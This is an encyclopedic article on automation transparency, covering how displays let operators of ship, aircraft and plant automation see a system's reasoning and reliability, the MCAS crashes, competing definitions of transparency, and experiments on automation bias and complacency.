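# Automation Transparency: Showing Operators How an Automated System Reasons and How Reliable It Is

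## Background: people who supervise automated systems

Automation transparency is the design principle that people who supervise an automated system, or take advice from one, should be able to see what it is doing, why, what it predicts will happen next and how far they can trust it. Researchers developed the idea mainly for aircraft, industrial plants, military drones and ships, where a machine does most of the routine work but a person is still responsible for the result. That person is the operator, a term that covers a pilot watching an autopilot, a technician in a control room and a doctor deciding whether to follow a computer's diagnosis.

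Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes overseeing an automated system as supervisory control, in which a person monitors the machine's actions, receives feedback and tells it what to do next. The operator does little hands-on work, and mostly judges whether the machine is getting things right and steps in when it isn't.

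### A ship's officer and a collision-avoidance aid

One example is the officer of the watch, who is in charge of a ship's bridge at a given hour. The officer has to avoid other ships while obeying the COLREGs, the international navigation rules that determine which ship gives way and which holds course. A radar plotting aid tracks each nearby vessel and calculates how close it will come (the "closest point of approach") and in how many minutes. The officer decides whether that is too close and what to do about it.

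*Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) examines Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring, a product of the Finnish company Wärtsilä. The system suggests a change of course or speed and can show on the electronic chart how the manoeuvre would unfold. Nineteen Swedish navigators, seven of them fourth-year students, took part in simulator trials with and without it. They saw it as an advisory tool for picturing how traffic might develop, which most navigators find hard to do unaided.

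The aid assumes that every other ship will keep its present course and speed. If a ferry ahead is about to turn for its harbour, the suggested manoeuvre may be geometrically correct but poor seamanship. An officer who knows about the assumption and the ferry's habits can discount the suggestion at once, but one who doesn't has only a line on a chart to go by.

A still more automated system plans the manoeuvre and carries it out. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that tries many combinations of course and speed and scores the resulting paths. For a traffic situation S, it picks the path τ with the lowest total cost φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ), where each f is one of seven costs, including the risk of collision, a breach of the rules and a departure from the planned speed. It repeats the calculation every five seconds. The human supervisor either approves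 the proposed path or takes control of the ship. Jose and colleagues expect ships to need such supervisors for the foreseeable future, because sensing, ship handling and the rules together make the problem too hard to leave to the machine. The planner's reasons for a manoeuvre are in the seven costs it calculates, but a supervisor who sees only the chosen path can't tell which of them determined the choice.

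### Diagnosing, recommending and acting

These examples differ in how much of the work the machine takes over. Aylward and colleagues classify such systems with a scheme that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The scheme splits a task into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree.

| Stage | On the bridge | What the officer still does |
| --- | --- | --- |
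| Acquiring information | Radar and ship transponders report positions | Works out what the positions mean |
| Analysing it | The plotting aid calculates the closest approach | Decides whether to act, and how |
| Selecting a decision | The aid suggests a change of course or speed | Accepts or rejects it, then steers |
| Carrying it out | The system steers the path | Watches, and takes over if necessary |

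A decision aid is a system that diagnoses a situation or recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person. The plotting aid only diagnoses, while Wärtsilä's product also recommends. The difference matters for transparency because it changes what the operator has to check. The officer can compare a diagnosis with the view from the window. To check a recommendation, the officer also has to consider the manoeuvres the machine rejected, which are usually not on the screen. When the automation itself acts, the operator has to notice a mistake in time to undo it.

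### Reliability, trust and reliance

Reliability is the proportion of cases in which the automation is correct. Even when a warning system is highly reliable, most of its alarms can be false if danger is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ship's collision warning is right in 95% of both dangerous and harmless encounters, and that one encounter in a hundred is dangerous. Over 10,000 encounters, it will sound for 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about five alarms in six will be false.

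Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call the neglect of useful automation "disuse". In a single case, this means rejecting the automation's output when it is right. They trace much disuse to false alarms, and many of the false alarms to designers who set the threshold without considering how rare the danger is. They call over-reliance "misuse", which in a single case means accepting the output when it is wrong. Misuse can result from automation bias, in which operators rely on the machine's cue instead of looking at the evidence themselves, or from complacency, in which they check too seldom.

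Correcting either overreliance or underreliance on automation can easily cause the other. A warning that makes officers suspicious of every suggestion will lead them to reject some good turns as well as some bad ones.

Trust, an attitude towards the system, is different from reliance, which is acting on its output. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed 66 seafarers and nautical students, who looked at pictures of two developing encounters, first alone and then with the output of a "maritime assistant". On a five-point scale, the typical respondent was neutral about statements that praised the assistant and mildly disagreed with statements that called it unreliable or deceptive, for example. Asked whether they had changed their intended action after seeing its output, respondents mostly said no.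 The assistant was always right, and they had generally reached the right answer without it, so they had little to change. Their answers therefore don't establish that they trusted the assistant moderately but relied on it little, and the survey can't show what they would have done with bad advice. Some of them worried about this, and about junior officers who would "no longer learn to judge traffic situations by their own".

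### Situation awareness and workload

Researchers who test displays on operators usually also measure situation awareness and workload. In the theory that the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995, situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A ship's officer may see the echo of a fishing boat on the radar (perception), realise that the boat is hauling nets and can't easily turn (comprehension) and foresee that it will block the ship's escape route in ten minutes (projection). Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. Experimenters ask people to rate their workload, test how well they do a second task at the same time, or measure physiological signs such as heart rate.

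Automation generally aims to reduce workload, but an operator with less to do may lose track of what is going on. Extra information on the screen could restore that awareness, but reading it could add to the workload again. Workload does not always increase, however. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (van de Merwe, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 34 navigators in which transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload.

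### How the demand for visible automation arose

The worry about what automation does to its operators is at least forty years old. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper about process plants with some examples from flight decks, gave it its classic form. Designers who think of people as unreliable automate everything they can, and leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The result is an arbitrary collection of tasks that includes the hardest ones. (Parasuraman and Riley later called automation of this kind, which ignores its consequences for human performance, "abuse".)

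Bainbridge then examined what those tasks require. Taking over a process by hand requires skills that fade without use, so a once expert operator may make the plant swing around its target, as a novice would. The operator also needs a feel for the plant's current state. People who ran plants manually would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get this feel, but there is no time for this in an emergency. Monitoring is difficult too, because experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can effectively monitor a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. A more basic problem is that if a company installs a computer because it can decide faster and consider more factors than a person, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor's task is impossible.

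Bainbridge considered better displays as one remedy but had reservations about them. A screen can show the target values operators need to judge the automatic control, but they will not watch it if the control almost never fails. If people have to follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer must decide by methods and at a pace that they can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. Bainbridge also cited a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse because the operators made the decisions anyway, and checking the computer only added to their work. Bainbridge suspected that operators might learn very little about the plant from a display so clear that they never had to think about it.

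*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989), published by the Royal Society in 1990, accepts most of the problems attributed to automation but disputes their cause. In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power, and the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. In another incident, a plane at 35,000 feet was losing fuel from one wing, and again the autopilot quietly held the plane level. This time the flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading, so the captain looked around the cockpit and saw that the control wheel had turned to the right.

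Norman asked the reader to imagine that the captain had handed the plane to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The flying would be just as automatic for the captain, but a first officer who had to correct more and more would probably mention it. In Norman's view, the autopilot lacked this kind of feedback. It was capable enough to take over the flying but not to keep the crew informed, which Norman considered the worst combination. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman again argued that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because its supervisors learn to expect it to work.

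The thought experiment is appealing, but it overstates how well human colleagues communicate. Norman's own paper describes a 1979 crash on Cape Cod in which the captain was incapacitated, and may have died, during the approach. The first officer did not notice because this captain seldom answered anyway. In both autopilot cases, the information was also already in the cockpit, because the autopilot moves the same wheel that the pilots use. During an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the flight engineer missed the turned wheel despite having read the accident report. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to build feedback that keeps a crew informed without annoying them.

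Surveys of pilots suggested that such trouble was common. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the Boeing 737-300 about its flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route. About two thirds of the 135 who replied agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. (Only 15% answered, and pilots with a story to tell may have been keener to do so. But an earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots by Earl Wiener had found roughly 55% in agreement, among pilots with over a year on the aircraft.)

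Many of the reports concerned the autopilot's modes, the settings that determine which target it holds, such as a speed or a rate of descent. Twenty-eight reports described mode changes that no pilot had commanded. For example, if a steep climb or descent pushed the airspeed out of its range, the system switched modes by itself, and the rate of climb or descent could change dramatically. In another case, air traffic control had told a crew to level off 2,000 feet below their planned cruising altitude, and they had not entered the new altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the plane did not descend. By the time they started down, the speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190, and the computer then flew the plane down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path.

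*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists typical questions from pilots, including "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?" Woods and Sarter say automation surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew does not fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about its present and future behaviour. Crews generally noticed the unexpected behaviour from the aircraft's movements and seldom from the displays, and by then there might be little room to recover.

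Woods and Sarter therefore distinguished the availability of data from observability, which depends on the mental work needed to extract meaning from the data. The turned control wheel was available as data, but its meaning was hard to extract. They judged a display by whether it helps people notice things they weren't looking for. They added that a view into the machine's reasoning is of limited use to operators who can't redirect the machine without switching it off.

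Researchers now mostly use the word transparency for what Norman called feedback and Woods and Sarter called observability or visibility. Beside the suggested turn, the screen on the bridge could show the officer the ships that the aid has detected, its assumption that they will hold their course, the rule it applied, the manoeuvres it rejected, or how often its suggestions have proved right. The questions are which of these to show, and whether an officer who saw them would reject more of the bad suggestions or just accept more suggestions, good and bad.

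## What automation transparency means

"Transparency" has several meanings. Some researchers use the word for what the screen shows, and others for what the operator understands. A ship's officer could have every fact about a collision-avoidance aid on the screen and still not know why it suggests a turn to starboard, so the aid would be transparent only in the first sense. Engineers who build remote-controlled robots use the word for machines that people hardly notice.

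*System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018), a review of research on robots that share control with people, calls transparency a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's phrase for a term with many meanings. Rajabiyazdi (2023) said "Transparency is a mess" in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, a talk on a project that gathered 46 experiments for comparison.

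### What the screen shows and what the operator understands

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, describe transparency as a long-standing rule for designers that the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities or effects should be "directly observable" in the interface. These are all facts about the machine, and an inspector could check whether the interface displays most of them without an operator present. People expect transparency to bring better understanding, more appropriate trust and more effective reliance, but these benefits are not part of the definition and might not materialise. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, added inner workings and performance to the list because they kept finding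 new items in the literature.

Mica Endsley, whose theory of situation awareness is described above, and two co-authors defined transparency in 2003 as "the understandability and predictability of the system". Endsley's slides *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* match understandability with the question "What is it doing?" and predictability with "What will it do next?" Both qualities depend on the user as well as the system. A captain may find a steering system easy to understand and predict, while a cadet looking at the same screen is baffled.

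The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report mainly about military uses of AI, adopts Endsley's definition and supplements it with one by Jessie Chen and colleagues. Under Chen's definition, a transparent system can "afford an operator's comprehension" of its intent, performance, plans and reasoning. The report singles out "display transparency", which provides "a real-time understanding of the actions of the AI system". Because this definition requires understanding, a screen that the operator doesn't understand isn't transparent, however much it shows.

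Other definitions focus on the user rather than the display. Wortham and colleagues, cited by Alonso and de la Puente, define transparency as the extent to which users understand a robot's ability, its intent and the constraints of its situation. *Perspectives-Observer-Transparency* (2024), a paper on how to model people who interact with machines, goes further and argues that no real object is transparent in itself and that only the observer's knowledge and experience make it so.

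In their influential review *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) recommend that designers show the automation's purpose and past performance, and reveal intermediate results of its calculations in a form that operators can understand. But they warn that "the mere availability of information will not ensure appropriate trust". Researchers often say such displays aim to support the operator's mental model, which is a working picture of how the machine behaves. The National Academies report, drawing on Lee and See's account of trust, argues that explanations of a system's reasoning can improve this picture.

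Two extreme cases illustrate how the definitions differ. In one, the screen shows everything about the automation, but nobody understands it. In the other, the screen shows nothing, but an operator with long experience can predict everything the automation does.

| Definition of transparency | Full display that nobody understands | Hidden system that a veteran can predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals, activities and so on are "directly observable" | Transparent | Not transparent |
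| The display provides "a real-time understanding" | Not transparent | Not transparent |
| The system is understandable and predictable, or users understand it | Not transparent | Transparent to the veteran |

(The first row takes "observable" to mean that the information is there to see. In Woods and Sarter's stricter sense of observability, the full display fails too.)

The choice of definition affects whether an experiment can test the claim that transparency helps people understand automation. Suppose a researcher gives one group of officers a plain screen and another group a detailed one, asks both groups what the aid will do next, and finds no difference in their answers. If transparency is what the screen shows, then transparency failed to improve understanding in this experiment. If transparency is understanding, the detailed screen wasn't transparent, and no result could count against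 the claim because it is true by definition.

Researchers who define transparency as understanding can still test whether people who understand a system rely on it more sensibly. But designers can influence understanding only indirectly, by changing the screen, the training or the machine. And if a researcher compares operators who understood an aid with operators who didn't, the first group may simply have been more attentive. Assigning screens at random avoids this problem.

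Experimenters mostly treat transparency as a property of the display, whichever definition they quote. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites both the National Academies' wording and Endsley's, but its two conditions differ in what is on the screen. Students in the experiment took advice from an automated aid on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. With low transparency, they saw how the aid assessed the importance of each vehicle's capabilities, and with high transparency they also saw how it had made its calculations and what it projected for each plan. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) explicitly takes the same approach, varying only how a robot's internal state was presented to the user and keeping its control software the same. Rajabiyazdi likewise selected experiments by whether they disclosed information about the automation, so the comparison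 included those in which disclosure did not help.

Automation transparency is best defined as the degree to which a system shows its operator its goals, activity, reasons, expected results and limits. Researchers can measure situation awareness to assess separately whether the operator takes in this information.

Sources differ on whether an aid's stated confidence in a particular piece of advice counts as transparency. The National Academies report includes it among the things that a transparent system should convey. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* treats confidence separately, on the grounds that it concerns statistical uncertainty and gives no insight into the machine's inner workings. An officer who reads that the aid is "somewhat" confident in a turn learns something about the aid's limits without learning why it recommended the turn. Since a screen can show confidence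 without reasons, or reasons without confidence, an experimenter who wants to know which helps has to vary them separately.

### Seeing into the machine and seeing through it

All these definitions concern what Skraaning and colleagues call seeing-into transparency, in which the machine's workings become visible. Other fields use the word in nearly the opposite sense, seeing-through transparency, in which the machine is so unobtrusive that the user notices only the task. A watch with a glass back is transparent in the first sense because the owner can see the gears, and a clean window is transparent in the second because people see the street without noticing the glass.

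The second sense is standard in teleoperation, where a person moves a control and a robot elsewhere copies the movement. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) explains that designers of these systems use short delays, good feedback and immersive displays to let operators perceive and handle the remote environment as if no automation lay in between. Alonso and de la Puente describe a similar goal for exoskeletons, which are powered frames worn on the limbs. A perfectly transparent exoskeleton follows the wearer's movements exactly and exerts no force that the wearer can feel. Engineers can measure this kind of transparency without asking what users understand. A communication delay makes a remote-controlled arm less transparent in this sense, even if a screen shows the length of the delay to the millisecond.

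Control room designers also use the second sense. According to the *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, an interface "should feel like a direct link to the system" and contain nothing that distracts users or adds steps to their work. But the guide also says that experts should be able to reach the data underlying summary indicators, such as one that shows a safety interlock as "OPEN" or "CLOSED". One interface can therefore serve both goals, provided that its designers know which they are pursuing at each point.

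*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) traces the contrast between "seeing into" and "seeing through" a system to a 2015 work by Christensen and Cheney. It also calls the two kinds of transparency "reflective transparency" and "transparency in use", and adds Ananny and Crawford's idea of "seeing across" a system, which means looking at the machine and the people and organisations around it.

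Skraaning and colleagues worry that designers from different disciplines will misunderstand each other. A contract that calls for "transparent automation" could lead one team to add displays and another to remove them. They propose calling seeing-into transparency "apparency", a term they credit to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea teleoperators. This would avoid the confusion, since nobody would use "apparent" to describe a machine that operators don't notice. But the term has not caught on. Skraaning and colleagues themselves use "seeing-into transparency" through most of their report, and van de Merwe and colleagues call "apparent" the better word but then return to "transparency".

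*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) points out that human-robot interaction researchers have no agreed definition of transparency, and that this may make it hard for regulators to apply rules that require or encourage it.

### Glass, translucent and black boxes

Skraaning and colleagues also sort automation designs by how much the operator can see. A glass box shows its workings, a black box shows only its inputs and outputs, and a translucent box gives a useful but limited view of its contents. They pair the boxes with three depths of comprehension that designers of future nuclear plants might aim for.

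- With full comprehension, operators have a deep understanding of how the automation works.
- With attainable comprehension, they have the means to form a simplified rationale for what an otherwise opaque system decides and does.
- With minimal comprehension, the automation appears invisible to them.

The glass box has several established design schemes, including the SAT model, which sets out in three levels what an automated agent should show its operator. Skraaning and colleagues found none for the translucent box. They suggest that designers might learn from relationships in which people work closely with an intelligent partner without knowing everything about it, such as those between a master and a butler, a rider and a horse, or a hunter and a dog. The suggestion is plausible, but an operator with a new decision aid and an hour of training lacks the years of experience that usually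 teach a rider what a horse's ear movements mean.

The term "black box" covers two different situations. Deep learning systems, which extract patterns from data through many layers of calculation, are opaque because even their developers can't easily follow them. A "fly-by-wire" computer, which translates a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, may be just as opaque to the pilot, but engineers can model it completely and have chosen to hide how it works. Skraaning and colleagues recognise this difference, which affects how each system could be made transparent. Engineers could reveal the flight computer's workings by adding a display, whereas the developers of a deep learning system would first have to find out what to display.

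Pairing the boxes with depths of comprehension also confuses, again, what the display shows with what the operator understands. An operator may see the workings of a glass box and not understand them. Skraaning and colleagues note that a glass box doesn't guarantee control either, since operators may see exactly what a machine is doing and be unable to change it.

### MCAS and electronic stability control

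Boeing wanted to put larger, more fuel-efficient engines on its 737, but they did not fit under the wings. It therefore mounted them further forward and higher up on the new model, the 737 MAX. This made pilots more likely to raise the nose too steeply during take-off and risk a stall. Because it is costly to train pilots on a new aircraft, Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the MAX handle like the 737s they already knew. If a sensor indicated too steep an angle during manual flight, MCAS adjusted the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down.

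Skraaning and colleagues treat MCAS as seeing-through design. If it had worked, pilots would have noticed only a familiar aeroplane. Boeing considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure but later merged it with the failure indicator for the speed trim system. With approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing left MCAS out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the MAX.

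On Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019, a faulty sensor reported that the nose was too high, and MCAS pushed it towards the ground. The pilots were supposed to counter this by trimming the stabiliser by hand, but they were struggling against a system whose intentions and behaviour they had no way to infer. The two crashes killed 346 people. (Skraaning and colleagues print 364, evidently by transposing two digits.)

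The cockpit lacked almost everything on Skraaning and Jamieson's list. Pilots could see one effect of the automation, the nose going down, but not which system was responsible, what its goal was or which sensor it used. The warning light that Boeing had considered might not have provided this information. It would have indicated a failure of MCAS, not its activation, and the software was responding to a false reading roughly as its designers intended.

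According to some accounts cited by Skraaning and colleagues, Boeing told pilots about MCAS only after the first crash. If so, the Ethiopian Airlines flight took off after this disclosure. Pilots who know that a system exists still need to recognise, within seconds and among other alarms, that it is the one moving the aircraft, which a bulletin can't show them.

The MCAS case is weaker evidence against hidden automation in general, because MCAS was unreliable as well as hidden. We can't tell from two crashes how much a better display alone would have helped. Skraaning and colleagues speculate that even a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had required consistent readings from several sensors, airlines had maintained the sensors better, and the cockpit had not overloaded the pilots and obscured the problem.

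Skraaning and colleagues also give an example of hidden automation that works well. Electronic stability control automatically compensates when a car loses traction during braking or steering, and it saves thousands of lives a year. Many cars flash a small lamp while it operates, but the driver has nothing to decide. The researchers see little technical reason to show drivers more. A driver in a skid would probably not benefit from seeing wheel-speed data.

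MCAS and stability control both make corrections that the person at the controls didn't ask for. They differ in what happens when the correction is wrong. Boeing assumed that MCAS was fail-safe and would never need human intervention, but the pilots were the only backup if that assumption was wrong. A system can reasonably stay out of sight if nobody will have to correct it, but if a person is the backup, the designer has to consider what that person would need to see when the system fails, even if failures are rare.

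That is a rough rule, and Skraaning and colleagues found no existing guidance on when to choose one principle over the other. Showing everything also has risks. They cite a 2009 experiment in a nuclear simulator in which seeing-into transparency overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. They also think Boeing's designers may have worried about giving pilots too many indications.

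A compromise is to change what the screen shows as the situation changes. Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues reviewed fourteen empirical papers in *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* and found a shift in emphasis from constant, high transparency to adaptive transparency. An adaptive MCAS might have shown pilots nothing in normal flight and alerted them when its input became doubtful. In the conference talk *Explainable and Transparent AI*, Endsley (2019) used the 737 MAX as an example and set the message "AOA Disagree" beside MCAS. AOA stands for angle of attack, which the faulty sensors measured, and the message means that the sensors contradict each other.

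### Transparent to whom, and when

MCAS was made of familiar parts such as sensors, software and actuators, so engineers could understand it, but the pilots could see nothing of it. Transparency to a system's builders is therefore different from transparency to its operators, although AI researchers often use the same word for both.

In that field, a model is interpretable if a person can follow how it turns inputs into outputs. Skraaning and colleagues write that developers can make an AI system understandable either by building an interpretable model from the start or by building an opaque one and explaining it afterwards, for instance with a simplified copy of the model or a ranking of the inputs that most influenced its output. Such an explanation may not match what the model did, which is known as the problem of faithfulness. Both methods were originally meant for developers, who want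 to find faults and have time to look for them. Interest later shifted towards end users, notably in a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA.

A system can be interpretable without being transparent to its operator. The manoeuvre planner that Jose and colleagues describe is an example if its supervisor sees only the chosen path, because a developer can still inspect the costs behind it. A deep learning system whose internal calculations nobody can follow can still be partly transparent if it displays its current goal, the ships it has detected, its planned course and its record of past errors. It can't easily display its reasons, which is a serious gap, but an officer who sees this display knows more about the system than a supervisor who sees only a path.

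Endsley's talk distinguishes transparency from explainability mainly by time. Explanations often come after the fact, focus on why the system did something, and are separate from its actions and outputs. Transparency works in real time, covers everything the operator and the system need to share about the situation, and is part of the operator's interface. The National Academies report makes the same distinction. Its committee thought that operators in fast-moving situations would rely on the display for their decisions, and that explanations would mostly help them build a better mental model for next time.

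The division is less clear for a decision aid, which gives its advice before the operator acts. If the screen names the navigation rule behind a suggested turn, it explains a choice the machine has already made, but it also informs the officer's decision whether to accept the turn. The National Academies report allows for this case, saying that explanations can directly affect decisions if people have time to process them.

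An explanation can also be timely but useless. MYCIN, an early expert system, could explain its conclusions by listing the chain of rules it had followed. Such traces improved trust and insight, but the National Academies report finds them unsatisfactory as explanations for people. It borrows the word "soliloquies" for accounts that reproduce a system's entire thought process. These accounts contain more than the listener wants to know, and may also rest on a kind of reasoning the listener doesn't understand.

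Some researchers doubt that the display is the right place for much of this information. Miller (2021), cited in the National Academies report, argues that people in demanding military settings will be too busy to evaluate an AI system as it works, so they should learn about it in training and briefings beforehand or in debriefings afterwards. Others argue that if a system keeps learning, earlier training will become out of date. The two positions are compatible when the system changes slowly. For example, an officer can learn in training that the aid assumes other ships will hold their course, but needs the display to see which ships it has currently detected.

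Regulators, investigators and the public need different information again. IEEE 7001 is a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems that IEEE (2022), the engineers' professional association, approved in December 2021 and published the following March. As IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains, it distinguishes five groups:

- users, who need a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why
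- people who certify the system and have to scrutinise its processes
- investigators, who trace the internal steps that may have led to an accident
- expert advisers in lawsuits and administrative proceedings
- the wider public

For each group, the standard sets out five levels of transparency, from minimally acceptable to stringent. A designer can therefore choose a high level for one group and a low level for another. Alonso and de la Puente report that Winfield and Jirotka proposed equipping robots with an "ethical black box", modelled on the flight recorder, to help establish how and why an accident happened. Such a recorder would make a robot far more transparent to investigators, but not to the person operating it at the time.

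Telling a regulator about a system doesn't inform its operators either. The FAA knew about MCAS but approved its removal from the pilots' manual. The FAA's own understanding of MCAS also depended on how Boeing presented it. Boeing described it as an addition to the speed trim system. According to Boeing's meeting minutes, emphasising MCAS as "a new function" might mean more certification work and more training.

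ISO's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, a standard published in November 2025, classifies the information that various parties may need about an AI system. A company could give regulators and customers thorough documentation of this kind without changing what the operator sees on screen.

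## Automation bias and complacency, and how they differ from transparency

Automation bias and complacency are failings in how people use automation, and transparent displays are supposed to reduce both. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced automation bias in 1996. They defined it as using a decision aid's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition that Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, still use. (A heuristic is a mental shortcut.)

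Automation bias is defined by how a person reaches a decision, not by whether the decision is right. An officer who accepts a suggested turn without looking at the radar shows automation bias even if the turn is good. But experimenters can't easily detect a shortcut that leads to the right answer, so they mostly count errors in cases where the automation is wrong.

People who rely on automation can make two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, a collision alarm that relies on ships' transponders gives no warning about a small boat without one, and the officer, who would have seen the boat from the window, does not look. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction or warning, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, an officer makes a turn the system suggests, even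 though it is towards a yacht in plain view.

### The experiment of Skitka, Mosier and Burdick

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on these errors in "Does Automation Bias Decision-making?" (1999). Skitka's final report to NASA, in *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes on a personal computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when any of four gauges entered a red zone.

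Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed, of the 6 events that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
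| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | (received none) |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid therefore missed 41% of the unannounced events, against 3% for students without it, and they followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but the average in the table implies 59%. The 65% may be the commission rate in the wrong place.)

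Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) said that the gap should "set off alarm bells" about modern cockpits. However, students with the aid did better overall. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the twelve where it did not. Whether the overall gain makes the aid worth using depends on the events, because the experiment counted them all equally, while on a real flight one missed warning can matter more than a hundred correctly reported waypoints.

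On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. They guessed that it announced 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when both true figures were 94%. Students who thought it gave more bad instructions made fewer errors. But errors were more common among students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints, so students could doubt the aid and still leave the monitoring to it.

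In a second experiment, Skitka's group tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some students learned in training that they must verify every instruction. Others also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. The number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six, did not change significantly with training, the prompt or a second crew member. Training about the two kinds of error did reduce commission errors. It may have helped only with these because an instruction on the screen can remind people to check it, whereas nothing prompts them to look for an event that the aid misses.

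### Automation bias with AI advice

Experimenters often isolate commission errors by asking people for a judgement before showing them the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, favours this approach and counts "negative consultations", in which wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgement. It also cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, in which wrong advice from clinical decision aids made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely.

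*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar method to compare people at West Point, the United States Military Academy, with the general public. Participants identified what they were shown, received a suggestion said to come from an AI or another source, and could then change their answer. The study defined automation bias as switching to a wrong AI suggestion. This happened 143 times (9.0%) in one group and 20 times (3.9%) in the other. In both groups, participants were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

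These rates are low, perhaps partly because of the method. Participants had already committed to an answer, which people using a decision aid don't normally have to do. The experiment also couldn't detect omission errors, as *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges.

A 2023 experiment with radiologists found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

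Doctors who know about AI's weaknesses are also vulnerable to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint, reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, they diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free advice. Because the comparison group had good advice, this gap combines the harm from bad suggestions with the loss of good ones, so it doesn't measure automation bias alone. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects.

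### Complacency and the attentional account

Complacency means checking automation less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. The word entered aviation through investigations of accidents in which crews had assumed that all was well and had not looked. Automation bias mainly concerns how people make decisions with an aid, while complacency mainly concerns how they monitor a machine that does the work. The two overlap in omission errors, so either term could reasonably describe what happened when Skitka's students missed a gauge in the red zone because the aid did not alert them.

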